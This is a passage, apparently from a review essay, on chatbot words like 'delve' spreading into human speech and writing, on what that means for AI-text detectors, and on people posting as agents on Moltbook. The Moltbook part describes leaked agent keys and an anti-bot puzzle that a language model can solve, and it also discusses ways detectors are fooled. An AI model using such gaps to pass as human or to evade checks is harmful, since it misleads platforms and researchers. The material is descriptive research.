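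That left human feedback as the main suspected cause. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this explanation in two steps. They first gave the opening halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and a version Meta had trained further on demonstrations and preference data. Each version wrote the rest. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and "underscore" 4.3 times, compared with 51.4 and 124.9 times for the further-trained version. The overuse therefore appears after pretraining on web text, though this comparison can't separate the effect of preference data from that of demonstrations.

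In the second step, Juzek and Ward tested whether people like these words. They had the trained Llama generate 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, scored every version by how heavily it used the words that the trained model favours, and chose 30 pairs of similar length with the largest differences in score. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because developers often hire annotators there. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% were for the version with more of the favoured words.

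They call this preference highly significant, but they base that on a test that treats all 4,039 choices as independent, when each person made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The data are therefore quite compatible with a true figure of 50%, or no preference, and the experiment is suggestive at best.

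If the preference is real, its small size is not a problem for the theory, because training can amplify it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. Suppose the developer trains the model to maximise its reward minus β times its drift from the starting model. Fully optimised, the model's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the other one rise by a factor of

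e^(gap / β)

With β = 0.1 the odds rise 2.6-fold, and with β = 0.02 about 120-fold. The trained Llama used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model. The comparison is loose because people judged whole abstracts rather than single words, but it shows that a preference too slight for annotators to notice could produce an obvious habit.

The 2025 experiment did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained it. They knew of a backlash against the word, partly from their own earlier experiment, in which 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without words that ChatGPT overuses. When one abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other about 58% of the time. Participants in 2025 may have reacted similarly to "nuanced". They chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5%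 for the other pairs. Both comparisons were not planned in advance and relied on few abstracts. Still, they raise the possibility that annotators taught models to use certain words and that later annotators, having learned where the words come from, began to mark them down.

### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

Written text is a poor place to look for changes in people's own vocabulary. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a rise in chatbot words in writing reflects both text drafted by a model and text by people whose vocabulary has shifted. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts instead. The latest version of their paper covers episodes up to April 2026.

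They collected 1,407,131 episodes and used software to keep those in which at least two people took turns speaking. They then removed episodes that sounded scripted, using a classifier trained on people's ratings of how spontaneous a recording was, based on filler words, hesitations and repetitions. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

Counting "delve" before and after ChatGPT's release would not be enough, because words drift in and out of use anyway. The researchers needed an estimate of how often people would have said it if ChatGPT had never come out. A synthetic control provides one by blending other words whose use had followed a similar path. For "delve", the researchers:

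1. measured the share of episodes containing each word in every month for six years before the release
2. set aside words that ChatGPT overuses or underuses, along with the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since a speaker who says "delve" more may say "explore" less
3. picked the 100 remaining words whose history was most like that of "delve"
4. chose weights for those words so that their blend matched "delve" as closely as possible before the release

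If yⱼₜ is the share of episodes in month t that contain word j, the estimate for "delve" in that month is

ŷₜ = w₁y₁ₜ + w₂y₂ₜ + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀ₜ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

The weights then stay fixed. If the blend implies that 1% of episodes in a later month would have contained "delve" but 1.44% did, the estimated effect is a 44% rise.

No blend matches a word's use exactly, so the researchers repeated the procedure on each of the 100 other words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word. None diverged from its blend as sharply as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts.

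| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 44% is 22% to 63%. Sports podcasts, where exposure to ChatGPT's prose is presumably lowest, showed a slight decline over the same months.

Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly so. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier, made-up release dates, these words showed no such increase. "Delve" and some others later became less common again, but "meticulous", "showcase" and "boast", which few people have heard is a sign of AI, stayed at their higher levels.

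The method's weak point is its assumption that ChatGPT did not change people's use of the blended words. If it did, the estimate is off by an unknown amount. This matters more for the later figures, because by 2026 the blend is used to predict more than three years ahead, and people have read a good deal of chatbot prose in that time.

### Words that outlast the conversation

Podcasts can't show how any one speaker picked up a word, so the same researchers ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the person guessed which one it was, then described the correct picture aloud. For each of nine things in the pictures, the chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random.

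After 12 rounds of the game and three minutes of unrelated arithmetic and pattern puzzles, people described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, its synonym 23% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. During the game the first two figures had been 61% and 17%, so most of the effect remained after the break. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

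Random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot caused the change, but weaker evidence that the change lasts. Three minutes is a short time, and participants were describing the pictures for a future player of the same game, so they had reason to keep using words that had just worked. The study also had no group that played with a person. The researchers say the effect is about as large as those in studies of conversations between people, which suggests that chatbots influence word choice about as much as people do.

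When asked at the end which of the two words they preferred for each picture, participants picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Choosing between words is closer to an annotator's work than speaking aloud is.

### A smaller study of the same question

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) also examined unscripted podcasts about science and technology, and found that "delve" rose from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words. This 47% increase was not statistically significant, but it is almost the same as the 44% that Yakura's team found in their larger study.

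The difference is mainly one of sample size. Anderson and colleagues had 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from 2023 to 2025. Their rates imply only about 32 uses of "delve" in the first period and 50 in the second. With so few uses, the true change could be anything from a slight fall to more than a doubling, and a rise of 44% is well within that range. Lex Fridman's podcast also supplied about a quarter of all the words, so a few guests who often say "delve" could shift the result.

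Timing may matter too. The larger study measured its 44% around the word's peak. Anderson's team pooled everything from 2023 to 2025, which includes the early months, the peak and the start of the decline.

As a group, the 20 chatbot words in the smaller study became significantly more common, rising by a weighted average of roughly 23%, while a set of synonyms barely changed. "Boast" more than doubled, which agrees with the larger study. But "realm" and "crucial", which ChatGPT also overuses, became significantly less common. "Align" became more common, but people on technology podcasts had started talking about aligning AI. Anderson and colleagues add that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have sped up an existing change. They had no synthetic control to test this, so the larger study provides better evidence about cause.

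### The fall in writing

In March and April 2024, several research teams published lists of words that had suddenly become common in scientific papers and peer reviews. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million preprints from 2018 to 2024. From April 2024, "delve", "intricate", "realm" and others on the lists became less common. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common. They are too ordinary to make a reader suspicious, and the paper that singled them out had attracted less attention.

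The change extended beyond abstracts. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

The peak was nearly as high in papers that never mention language models, so it didn't come from researchers quoting chatbots. Of 17 words that an earlier study had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still above double by 2026.

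"Delve" also peaked in astronomy papers in 2024, even though astronomers' use of chatbots almost certainly kept growing. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate that the share of astronomy papers with traces of a model's help rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Those figures depend on assumptions about how astronomers would have written without chatbots, and other assumptions change the 2025 estimate by tens of percentage points.

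### Did people drop the word, or did the models?

Geng and Trotta think authors heard about the words and avoided them, either by editing a chatbot's text or by choosing among its answers. Kosch and colleagues think newer models stopped producing them. Only the first explanation would describe a looping effect in Hacking's sense, because authors who kept pasting in whatever the models produced wouldn't be reacting to a label.

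Geng and Trotta rely on timing. The decline began in April 2024, just after the lists came out and a month before the release of GPT-4o, the next major model. But a month is a short gap in a noisy series. Some authors had also been moving from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-4 before then, and this gradual change could have started the decline without the lists.

Kosch's team argue that authors who wanted to hide their use of AI would have dropped all the well-known words, but they dropped only some. This isn't very convincing either, because people avoid the words they have heard about, and "delve" was by far the most famous. "Underscore" supports the team's argument better, since it also appeared on published lists and its use still kept rising. But the team didn't test what any model writes.

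Yakura and colleagues had several OpenAI models edit abstracts from before ChatGPT, then compared the odds that an abstract contained "delve" before and after editing. GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5 reduced them to about 0.7 times the human level.

These figures support both sides. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is large enough to produce a steep fall even if no author knew about the problem. But GPT-4o still greatly overused the word, so the change of model can't by itself explain a return to normal. If CHI's 2026 papers followed the conference's usual calendar, authors submitted them in September 2025, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-5. Unless they were using another company's model, they would have done most of the writing while ChatGPT still overused "delve", so in many cases someone must have taken the word out.

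Saad and Ting calibrated their estimates on 392 astronomy papers whose authors openly state that they used a language model. Chatbot words became less conspicuous in these papers over time. Saad and Ting attribute this to authors adapting, but these authors have less reason than most to hide signs of model use, so a change in the models seems at least as likely.

Speech gives the strongest evidence for avoidance. In the sample of all subjects, use of "delve" fell to 35% below its level before ChatGPT. If people had picked up the word from ChatGPT and ChatGPT then stopped saying it, one would expect their use to return to about that level. Imitation of GPT-5 is unlikely to explain the further drop. GPT-5 uses "delve" only slightly less than people do, which should have almost no effect, given that a model that multiplied the odds of the word by 380 raised its use in speech by less than half.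 Embarrassment explains the drop more easily. It would also explain why the largest fall came in the sample where people had hardly adopted the word, since people can learn that "delve" makes them sound like a chatbot without ever having said it. The confidence interval for the 35% is wide, however, from 7% to 57%.

The word "underscore" kept becoming more common in CHI papers, but it became less common in podcasts after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that models put it in the papers, and writers may not have noticed it enough to take it out.

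Most plausibly, people avoided "delve" first, or at least early, and newer models later made avoiding it unnecessary. The two may be connected. Yakura and colleagues write that OpenAI reacted to the word's reputation, though their only evidence is that its models changed. If annotators had begun to mark "delve" down, as the 2024 experiment in India suggests, ordinary training on their labels would have changed the models in the same way without anyone at OpenAI deciding to do so. That would also count as a loop on Khalidi's broader view.

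Tsou's condition was that people must change enough for the old criterion to fail. It has failed for "delve", which was slightly rarer in CHI papers in 2026 than before ChatGPT. It is still unsettled how much of that is due to people and how much to the models. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found the same kind of shift in word preferences across 1.8 million articles, and concluded that its data couldn't separate the two causes either.

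### When an annotator's own taste has moved

Words that chatbots overuse can get back into training data through the web. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) examined 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer sites, many of which had banned ChatGPT's answers. By 2024, use of these words had risen about 14% above its earlier trend. The rise was about 29% compared with similar words on the sites where people seldom revise their answers, and there was no rise on the sites where they revise most. A developer who collects these pages for training also collects some of the chatbots' vocabulary, whether a model or a person typed it.

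Preference labels are a less visible route. An annotator who has absorbed a chatbot's style may honestly prefer answers written in it.

How strongly do people adapt to chatbots? Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Linguistic accommodation is the tendency to adjust one's language to a conversational partner. When A speaks and B replies, B's score for a given word is

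P(B uses the word | A has just used it) − P(B uses the word)

If a user writes "report" in 5% of all their messages, but in 19% of those that follow a ChatGPT message containing "report", the score is 0.14.

For common nouns, English-speaking users scored an average of 0.141 towards ChatGPT, while people talking to other people scored between 0.10 and 0.13. ChatGPT scored 0.442 towards its users, about three times their score towards it. The same imbalance appeared in all eight languages Blevins studied, and for small words such as pronouns and articles as well as nouns. The noun scores must partly reflect the subject rather than style, since it is hard to answer a question about a report without saying "report". That would raise ChatGPT's score in particular, because it mostly answers questions.

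People seem to adapt to a chatbot about as much as they would to another person. But a friend's pet phrase influences only a few people, and other friends have other phrases. Hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few models, so the small shifts in their language all go in the same direction. As with suggested labels, adding more annotators doesn't cancel these shifts out. Paid annotators are probably more exposed than most people because their job is to read chatbot answers.

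In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers of literary style exercises chose the AI-written version 55.3% of the time when they didn't know which was which. Labelling the same text as human rather than AI made them 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose it. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that people tended to prefer scientific text that a model had improved, particularly for clarity, but the five interviewed afterwards were mostly negative about AI writing.

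In most preference data a model wrote both answers, so an annotator who penalises "delve" for sounding like AI is rewarding the answer that is less recognisable as AI. Taken at face value, the 2025 percentages for pairs with and without "nuanced" would give a reward model a gap of about −0.14 for versions with the notorious word and +0.18 for versions with only the less famous ones. Training on such labels would remove the words that people recognise and encourage the rest, which is roughly what has happened in scientific prose since 2024. This doesn't prove that the labels were the cause, but it does mean that a preference label can depend on whether the annotator made it before or after a word became widely mocked.

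Nobody has measured how far annotators' preferences have moved, or whether the change is large enough to alter a reward model. The experiment with synonyms comes closest, but it involved mugs and cups and followed people for only a few minutes. Blevins measured replies within a conversation, but not users' preferences afterward. A direct test would ask the people who labelled comparisons before ChatGPT to label the same ones again. New annotators couldn't replace them, since their answers might differ simply because they are different people, and it is getting difficult to find anyone who hasn't read a lot of chatbot prose.

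## Telling human text from AI text when people change how they write

An AI-text detector relies on differences between human and AI writing, and human writing may be changing. Losing "delve" as a clue barely affects a detector that weighs many features at once. The effect would be larger if people's writing as a whole came to resemble a model's.

### The limit on any detector

A detector scores each text, and its user chooses a threshold above which to flag texts as AI-written. Some detectors base the score on how predictable the words are to a language model, because models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others are classifiers trained on texts labelled human or AI.

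The true-positive rate is the share of AI texts that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold score for flagging a text raises both rates. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, measures performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

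The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two sources of text differ. If 70% of AI texts have some combination of features that only 10% of human texts have, the difference is 0.6. TV is the largest such difference for any possible set of texts. It is 0 if people and models write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

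AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the definition of TV. The texts a detector flags are a set, so its true-positive rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. On a graph with false positives along the bottom and true positives up the side, this rules out a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. The remaining area is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the formula above.

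| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch while flagging 1% of human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |

Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to fall as models improved. They compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the estimated distance shrank as the model grew. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the patterns of groups. Grouping tokens can hide differences between two sources but can't create them, so the true distances may have been much larger.

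The formula also applies if people start to write more like models, but the change would have to be large to make detection much harder. Suppose a share c of human texts became indistinguishable from AI text and the rest stayed the same. TV would shrink to (1 − c) times its old value. Two thirds of human texts would have to become indistinguishable from AI text for TV to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. If 5% did, the highest possible AUROC would only fall from 0.92 to 0.91.

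A real detector can get worse much sooner than that. The limit applies to the best possible detector, based on exact information about how people and models write today. A detector trained on human text from 2021 may start to flag text as AI-written when it comes from people whose writing has changed since then, even if a newer detector could still tell their writing from a model's.

### More text from the same source

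Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. TV between human and AI text may be small for single sentences, but it rises towards 1 as more sentences are collected, provided that some difference remains. For example, someone who wants to know whether a bot runs a social media account can read all of its posts. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

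Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones. A reader who judges a single text by that phrase alone is right 60% of the time. If the reader has 25 independent texts from one source, and guesses AI if most of them contain the phrase and human otherwise, the guess is right 85% of the time. With 101 texts, it is right 98% of the time.

If people and models converge until the figures are 55% and 45%, the reader needs about 100 texts to do as well as with 25 before. This matches a general result from Chakraborty and colleagues that the amount of text needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. Halving that distance quadruples the amount of text needed, but detection is still possible. Texts that resemble each other, such as several posts on one topic, add less evidence, so a detector needs more of them.

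The argument is sound, but it helps some users of detectors much more than others. A moderator can look at an account's whole history, including when it posts, but a developer filtering a web corpus often has only one page by an unknown writer. Pooling text also assumes that it all came from a single source, so it works poorly on a website where people wrote some pages and a chatbot wrote others.

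### What a filter throws away

Suppose a developer has a million documents, 20% of them written by models, and a detector that catches 95% of the model-written ones. The table shows what happens if changes in how people write raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%.

| | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI documents discarded | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| Human documents discarded | 8,000 | 40,000 |
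| Human share of what is discarded | 4% | 17% |
| AI share of what is kept | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The last row suggests that developers might not notice the problem. A developer who checks the filtered corpus for leftover AI text will find it about as clean as before. The extra 32,000 human documents are among those discarded, which developers have less reason to inspect. The human share of the discarded documents also depends on how much AI text there was to begin with. If models had written only 5% of the documents, a false-positive rate of 5% would make half of the discarded documents human.

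When detectors mistake human text for AI text, they flag the people who write most like a model. Losing 5% of human text this way does more harm than losing 5% at random, which would do little. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors have a high false-positive rate for human text with a formulaic structure. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, cite earlier work in which detectors flagged non-native writers of English more often than native speakers.

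Suppose a tenth of the human documents come from people who have absorbed a chatbot's style, and the detector flags 41% of their documents but still only 1% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is then 5%, as in the table. These people wrote 82% of the human documents thrown away, and their share of the remaining human text drops from 10% to about 6%. The next model would be trained on human text that sounds less like a chatbot than people's actual writing does. If the developer also used the discarded documents as examples of AI writing to train a new detector, that detector would learn to make the same mistake.

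### Expert readers and current detectors

Some people are very good at telling human text from AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had readers judge non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by models. Four readers who seldom used language models, or never used them for writing, did no better than chance on the first 60 articles. They labeled about half of the human articles as AI and were confident in those judgments. Five readers who often used models for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one, which was written by AI.

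Individually, the five readers were less reliable, with false-positive rates from 1.3% to 12%. The reader with the highest rate also paid the most attention to typical AI vocabulary, which is what people are most likely to pick up from chatbots. Another, who relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer, caught nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro. Because the readers looked for different things, these individual mistakes didn't carry over to the vote. It wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, though professional journalists' work is a fairly easy test, and a sample of this size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 2%.

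The best software now does at least as well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models that were simply asked who had written each text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted to be human, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. At Gemini's false-positive rate, the filter in the example would discard about 80 human documents instead of 8,000.

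One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but Gemini's nearly identical score makes it less likely that the test favoured Pangram. A bigger limitation is that the researchers excluded the messiest material, including machine-translated spam and all texts in other languages. That was reasonable for measuring false positives, since those texts may be partly model-generated, but a web corpus contains many of them.

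Price may also keep developers from using the best detectors on everything. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $376 for Pangram, at its standard price, and $27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate. Checking a billion pages at the lower price would cost $27 million. Park and colleagues ran 13 cheaper public detectors on manuscripts from before ChatGPT and found false-positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. The worst results are partly due to the researchers using the same threshold for every detector, which suited some of them very badly.

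It is also unclear what should count as an error when a person writes a text and a model polishes it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after a model had lightly edited them, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38%. In one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words, yet the benchmark counts the result as AI-written. Pangram's makers require more editing than that before they count a text as AI-written. A developer has to decide which of these texts it wants to keep before it can say how accurate its filter is.

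People can evidently take ideas from a chatbot without writing like one. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, and the leading closed models classified the prose of at least 96% of these as human.

### Human writing after 2022

These results provide little evidence about whether people have become harder to tell from models, because researchers are surest that a text is human when it is old. A manuscript from 2019 can't have been written with ChatGPT, which didn't exist yet. If a detector flags a manuscript from 2024, the author may have used a chatbot, picked up its style, or done neither.

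Desai and colleagues ran into this problem with 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram considered human, and Gemini's rate rose from 0.01% to 0.5%. Journalists' style may have changed, or newer models may have written some of the articles without Pangram detecting it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that commercial detectors flagged 9–15% of recent abstracts. This result is equally ambiguous, because many of those flags could be correct given how many scientists now use chatbots.

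Park and colleagues' data cover the longest period. An editing company that employs one of them supplied 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, each before and after a professional edited it. The table shows the share that five of the detectors flagged as AI.

| Detector | Originals, 2018–22 | The same documents after editing | Originals, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
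| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% | 25.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

Some detectors flagged more of the newer originals and others flagged fewer, whereas one would expect every detector to flag more if people had simply begun to write like AI. For 11 of the 13 detectors, the newer originals' average score differed from the older ones' in the same direction that editing had moved the older ones' scores. The newer originals look as if someone had already edited them before they reached the editor. Editing also changed the detectors' scores less after 2022.

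The most likely explanation is that many authors now polish their English with a chatbot or grammar tool first. Some may also have learned to write more smoothly, and the company's customers may have changed. Park and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they had no record of how the customers wrote their drafts.

Handwritten essays from annual supervised exams would give a cleaner answer, because students can't consult a chatbot while writing them and the date of each essay is known. If the same detector flagged a larger share of the essays from 2026 than from 2019, the students' own writing would have changed.

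### Wikipedia's public list of signs

Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors, maintain a page called "Signs of AI writing", which lists habits typical of chatbots, with real examples from articles and drafts. They present it as advice rather than policy, and warn that not every text with these signs comes from a model. In a version quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), they also told readers that they could keep using em dashes. Models learned partly from Wikipedia, so some of the resemblance between its editors' writing and a chatbot's predates ChatGPT.

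Anyone can read the list, including the people and companies whose text it helps to identify. Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions, so contributors have a reason to avoid the signs whether or not they used a model. A developer can also use the page as a list of faults to correct in its model's prose, and the page may end up in a web corpus. OpenAI's instructions to keep reviewers' reasons secret were meant to prevent this sort of reaction, but Wikipedia's volunteers can't keep their reasons secret because they have to justify their decisions to each other in public.

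Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, studied how editors use such signs. They collected 11,882 tags that editors had placed between October 2024 and September 2026 on pages they believed contained AI text. About half of the tags came with a reason. The researchers describe a cycle in which editors notice features, name them and add them to the list, and the next editor then takes wording from it. Over time the reasons became shorter, and a growing share cited only a community noticeboard and named no feature.

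The range of reasons editors gave also kept growing. This could be because writers and models were dropping the old signs, or because editors were noticing more. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags that the researchers could trace to someone, so a few people's habits may explain much of the pattern. Morgenstern and colleagues studied the people who apply the label, not those who receive it, so their data can't show whether labelled writers change how they write in response.

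Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed students in Vermont, who took neutral, unemotional writing as a sign of AI, whereas the Wikipedia editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. The researchers argue that people often react to writing that seems wrong for its setting. An encyclopedia is supposed to be neutral, but a message from a friend isn't. A detector trained on Wikipedia's tags could therefore learn Wikipedia's norms for tone and apply them to writing from elsewhere.

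Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* tells editors not to trust their impressions too much, and cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90% of the time. Even at that accuracy, editors can wrongly tag many human-written pages as AI. Suppose models wrote 50 of 1,000 pages and people wrote the rest. An editor who judges 90% of each kind correctly will tag 45 AI pages and 95 human ones as AI.

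The guide recommends looking for several signs together, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. This reduces the risk of mistaking human text for AI text. If each of three signs appears in 10% of human texts and the signs are unrelated, only one human text in 1,000 shows all three. But someone who has absorbed a chatbot's style will tend to show the signs together, so this method protects that person much less than it protects other people.

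### Evidence that models are moving away from people

Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption that better models would write more like people may hold for base models but not for the assistants built from them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what people did in hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Newer base models predicted people's responses better than older ones. Training base models to be assistants made their predictions worse, and the loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

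These effects are small and concern choices in experiments, not prose. But they suggest why GPT-2 was a poor guide to the future of detection. It was a base model, while detectors need to distinguish people's writing from that of the assistants people use.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and models revise essays. It uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions changed the meaning of the essays a little, in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more and all in much the same direction, into a region of the researchers' map of meanings that contained no human essay. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models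 shifted the meaning substantially. With only 86 essays on one subject, the region may be empty just because few students had written anything similar, but the small sample doesn't as easily explain why the models' revisions moved in a common direction.

Models also have difficulty writing like a particular person when asked. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models imitated the styles of everyday authors, and GPTZero classified fewer than 55% of the imitations as human in every test, often fewer than 20%. The study used older models, and GPTZero may recognise some companies' models better than others.

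Desai and colleagues found that, by late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts by models from the three leading companies. But it and two other models attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's output, and the three models identified the same dry wit in Kimi's and Claude's texts. Detectors identify text by its style, so they can mistake a good imitation for the original.

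People don't seem to be imitating chatbots nearly that closely. Desai and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments from autumn 2026, with no list of candidates, and it named the right username for 31% of them. It must have relied partly on what people wrote about, but that result would be unlikely if everyone had begun to sound the same. A few borrowed words change a person's writing much less than a chatbot's revision does, so people who ask a model to tidy up their drafts are probably a bigger problem for detectors than people who have started to talk like one.

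## People who posted as AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, which are language models that run on a schedule, use software tools and can post without a person approving each message. Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026. It looks much like Reddit, and its tagline ends with "Humans welcome to observe" (*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, 2026). Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, declaring humanity obsolete and founding a religion about crustaceans. Screenshots of their posts made international news.

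People could also post on Moltbook, and nobody knows how much of the text is theirs. Researchers therefore risk recording what people did as the behaviour of AI. This is the opposite of the mistake a developer makes when a contractor relays a chatbot's answer and the developer records it as human text. AI-text detectors are little help, because a person can decide what an agent posts and have a chatbot write it.

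### How a person could post as an agent

Most of the early agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that appeared in November 2025. It runs a language model at set times and has it read a few text files, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character, and MEMORY.md, which holds notes on its past. Both owners and agents can edit these files. An owner can also tell an agent to post about something immediately, or post without using the model, since anyone who has the agent's access key can post in its name.

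For Moltbook's first few days, anyone could get every key. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a way into the site's database within minutes. The database contained 1.5 million keys, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. The site closed the last of these gaps early on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz's Gal Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post (Fortune, 2026).

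The database listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, or about 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio shows how easy it was to inflate the number of agents, since a short script could register them without limit. But someone could own 88 agents without writing any of their posts, so we can't tell from the ratio who wrote them.

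Moltbook now requires agents to solve a puzzle before they can post. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model. The puzzle also caught at least one account that was almost certainly automated. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the site briefly suspended eudaemon_0, which had posted 6,224 comments in 11 days, for failing the puzzle.

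Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it had bought the site (Republic World, *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook*, 2026). Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were due to join Meta's AI research division that month, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Moltbook was still running in July, but it had become quieter. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, counted 202,213 posts by 3,479 accounts over 15 days in April and May. That is about 13,500 a day, compared with nearly 43,000 on 31 January.

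Moltbook's official membership figures are a poor guide to activity. The site's counter showed 2,852,409 agents on 3 March, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). But Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, found posts or comments from only 181,585 agents between January and mid-June.

### Using the gaps between posts

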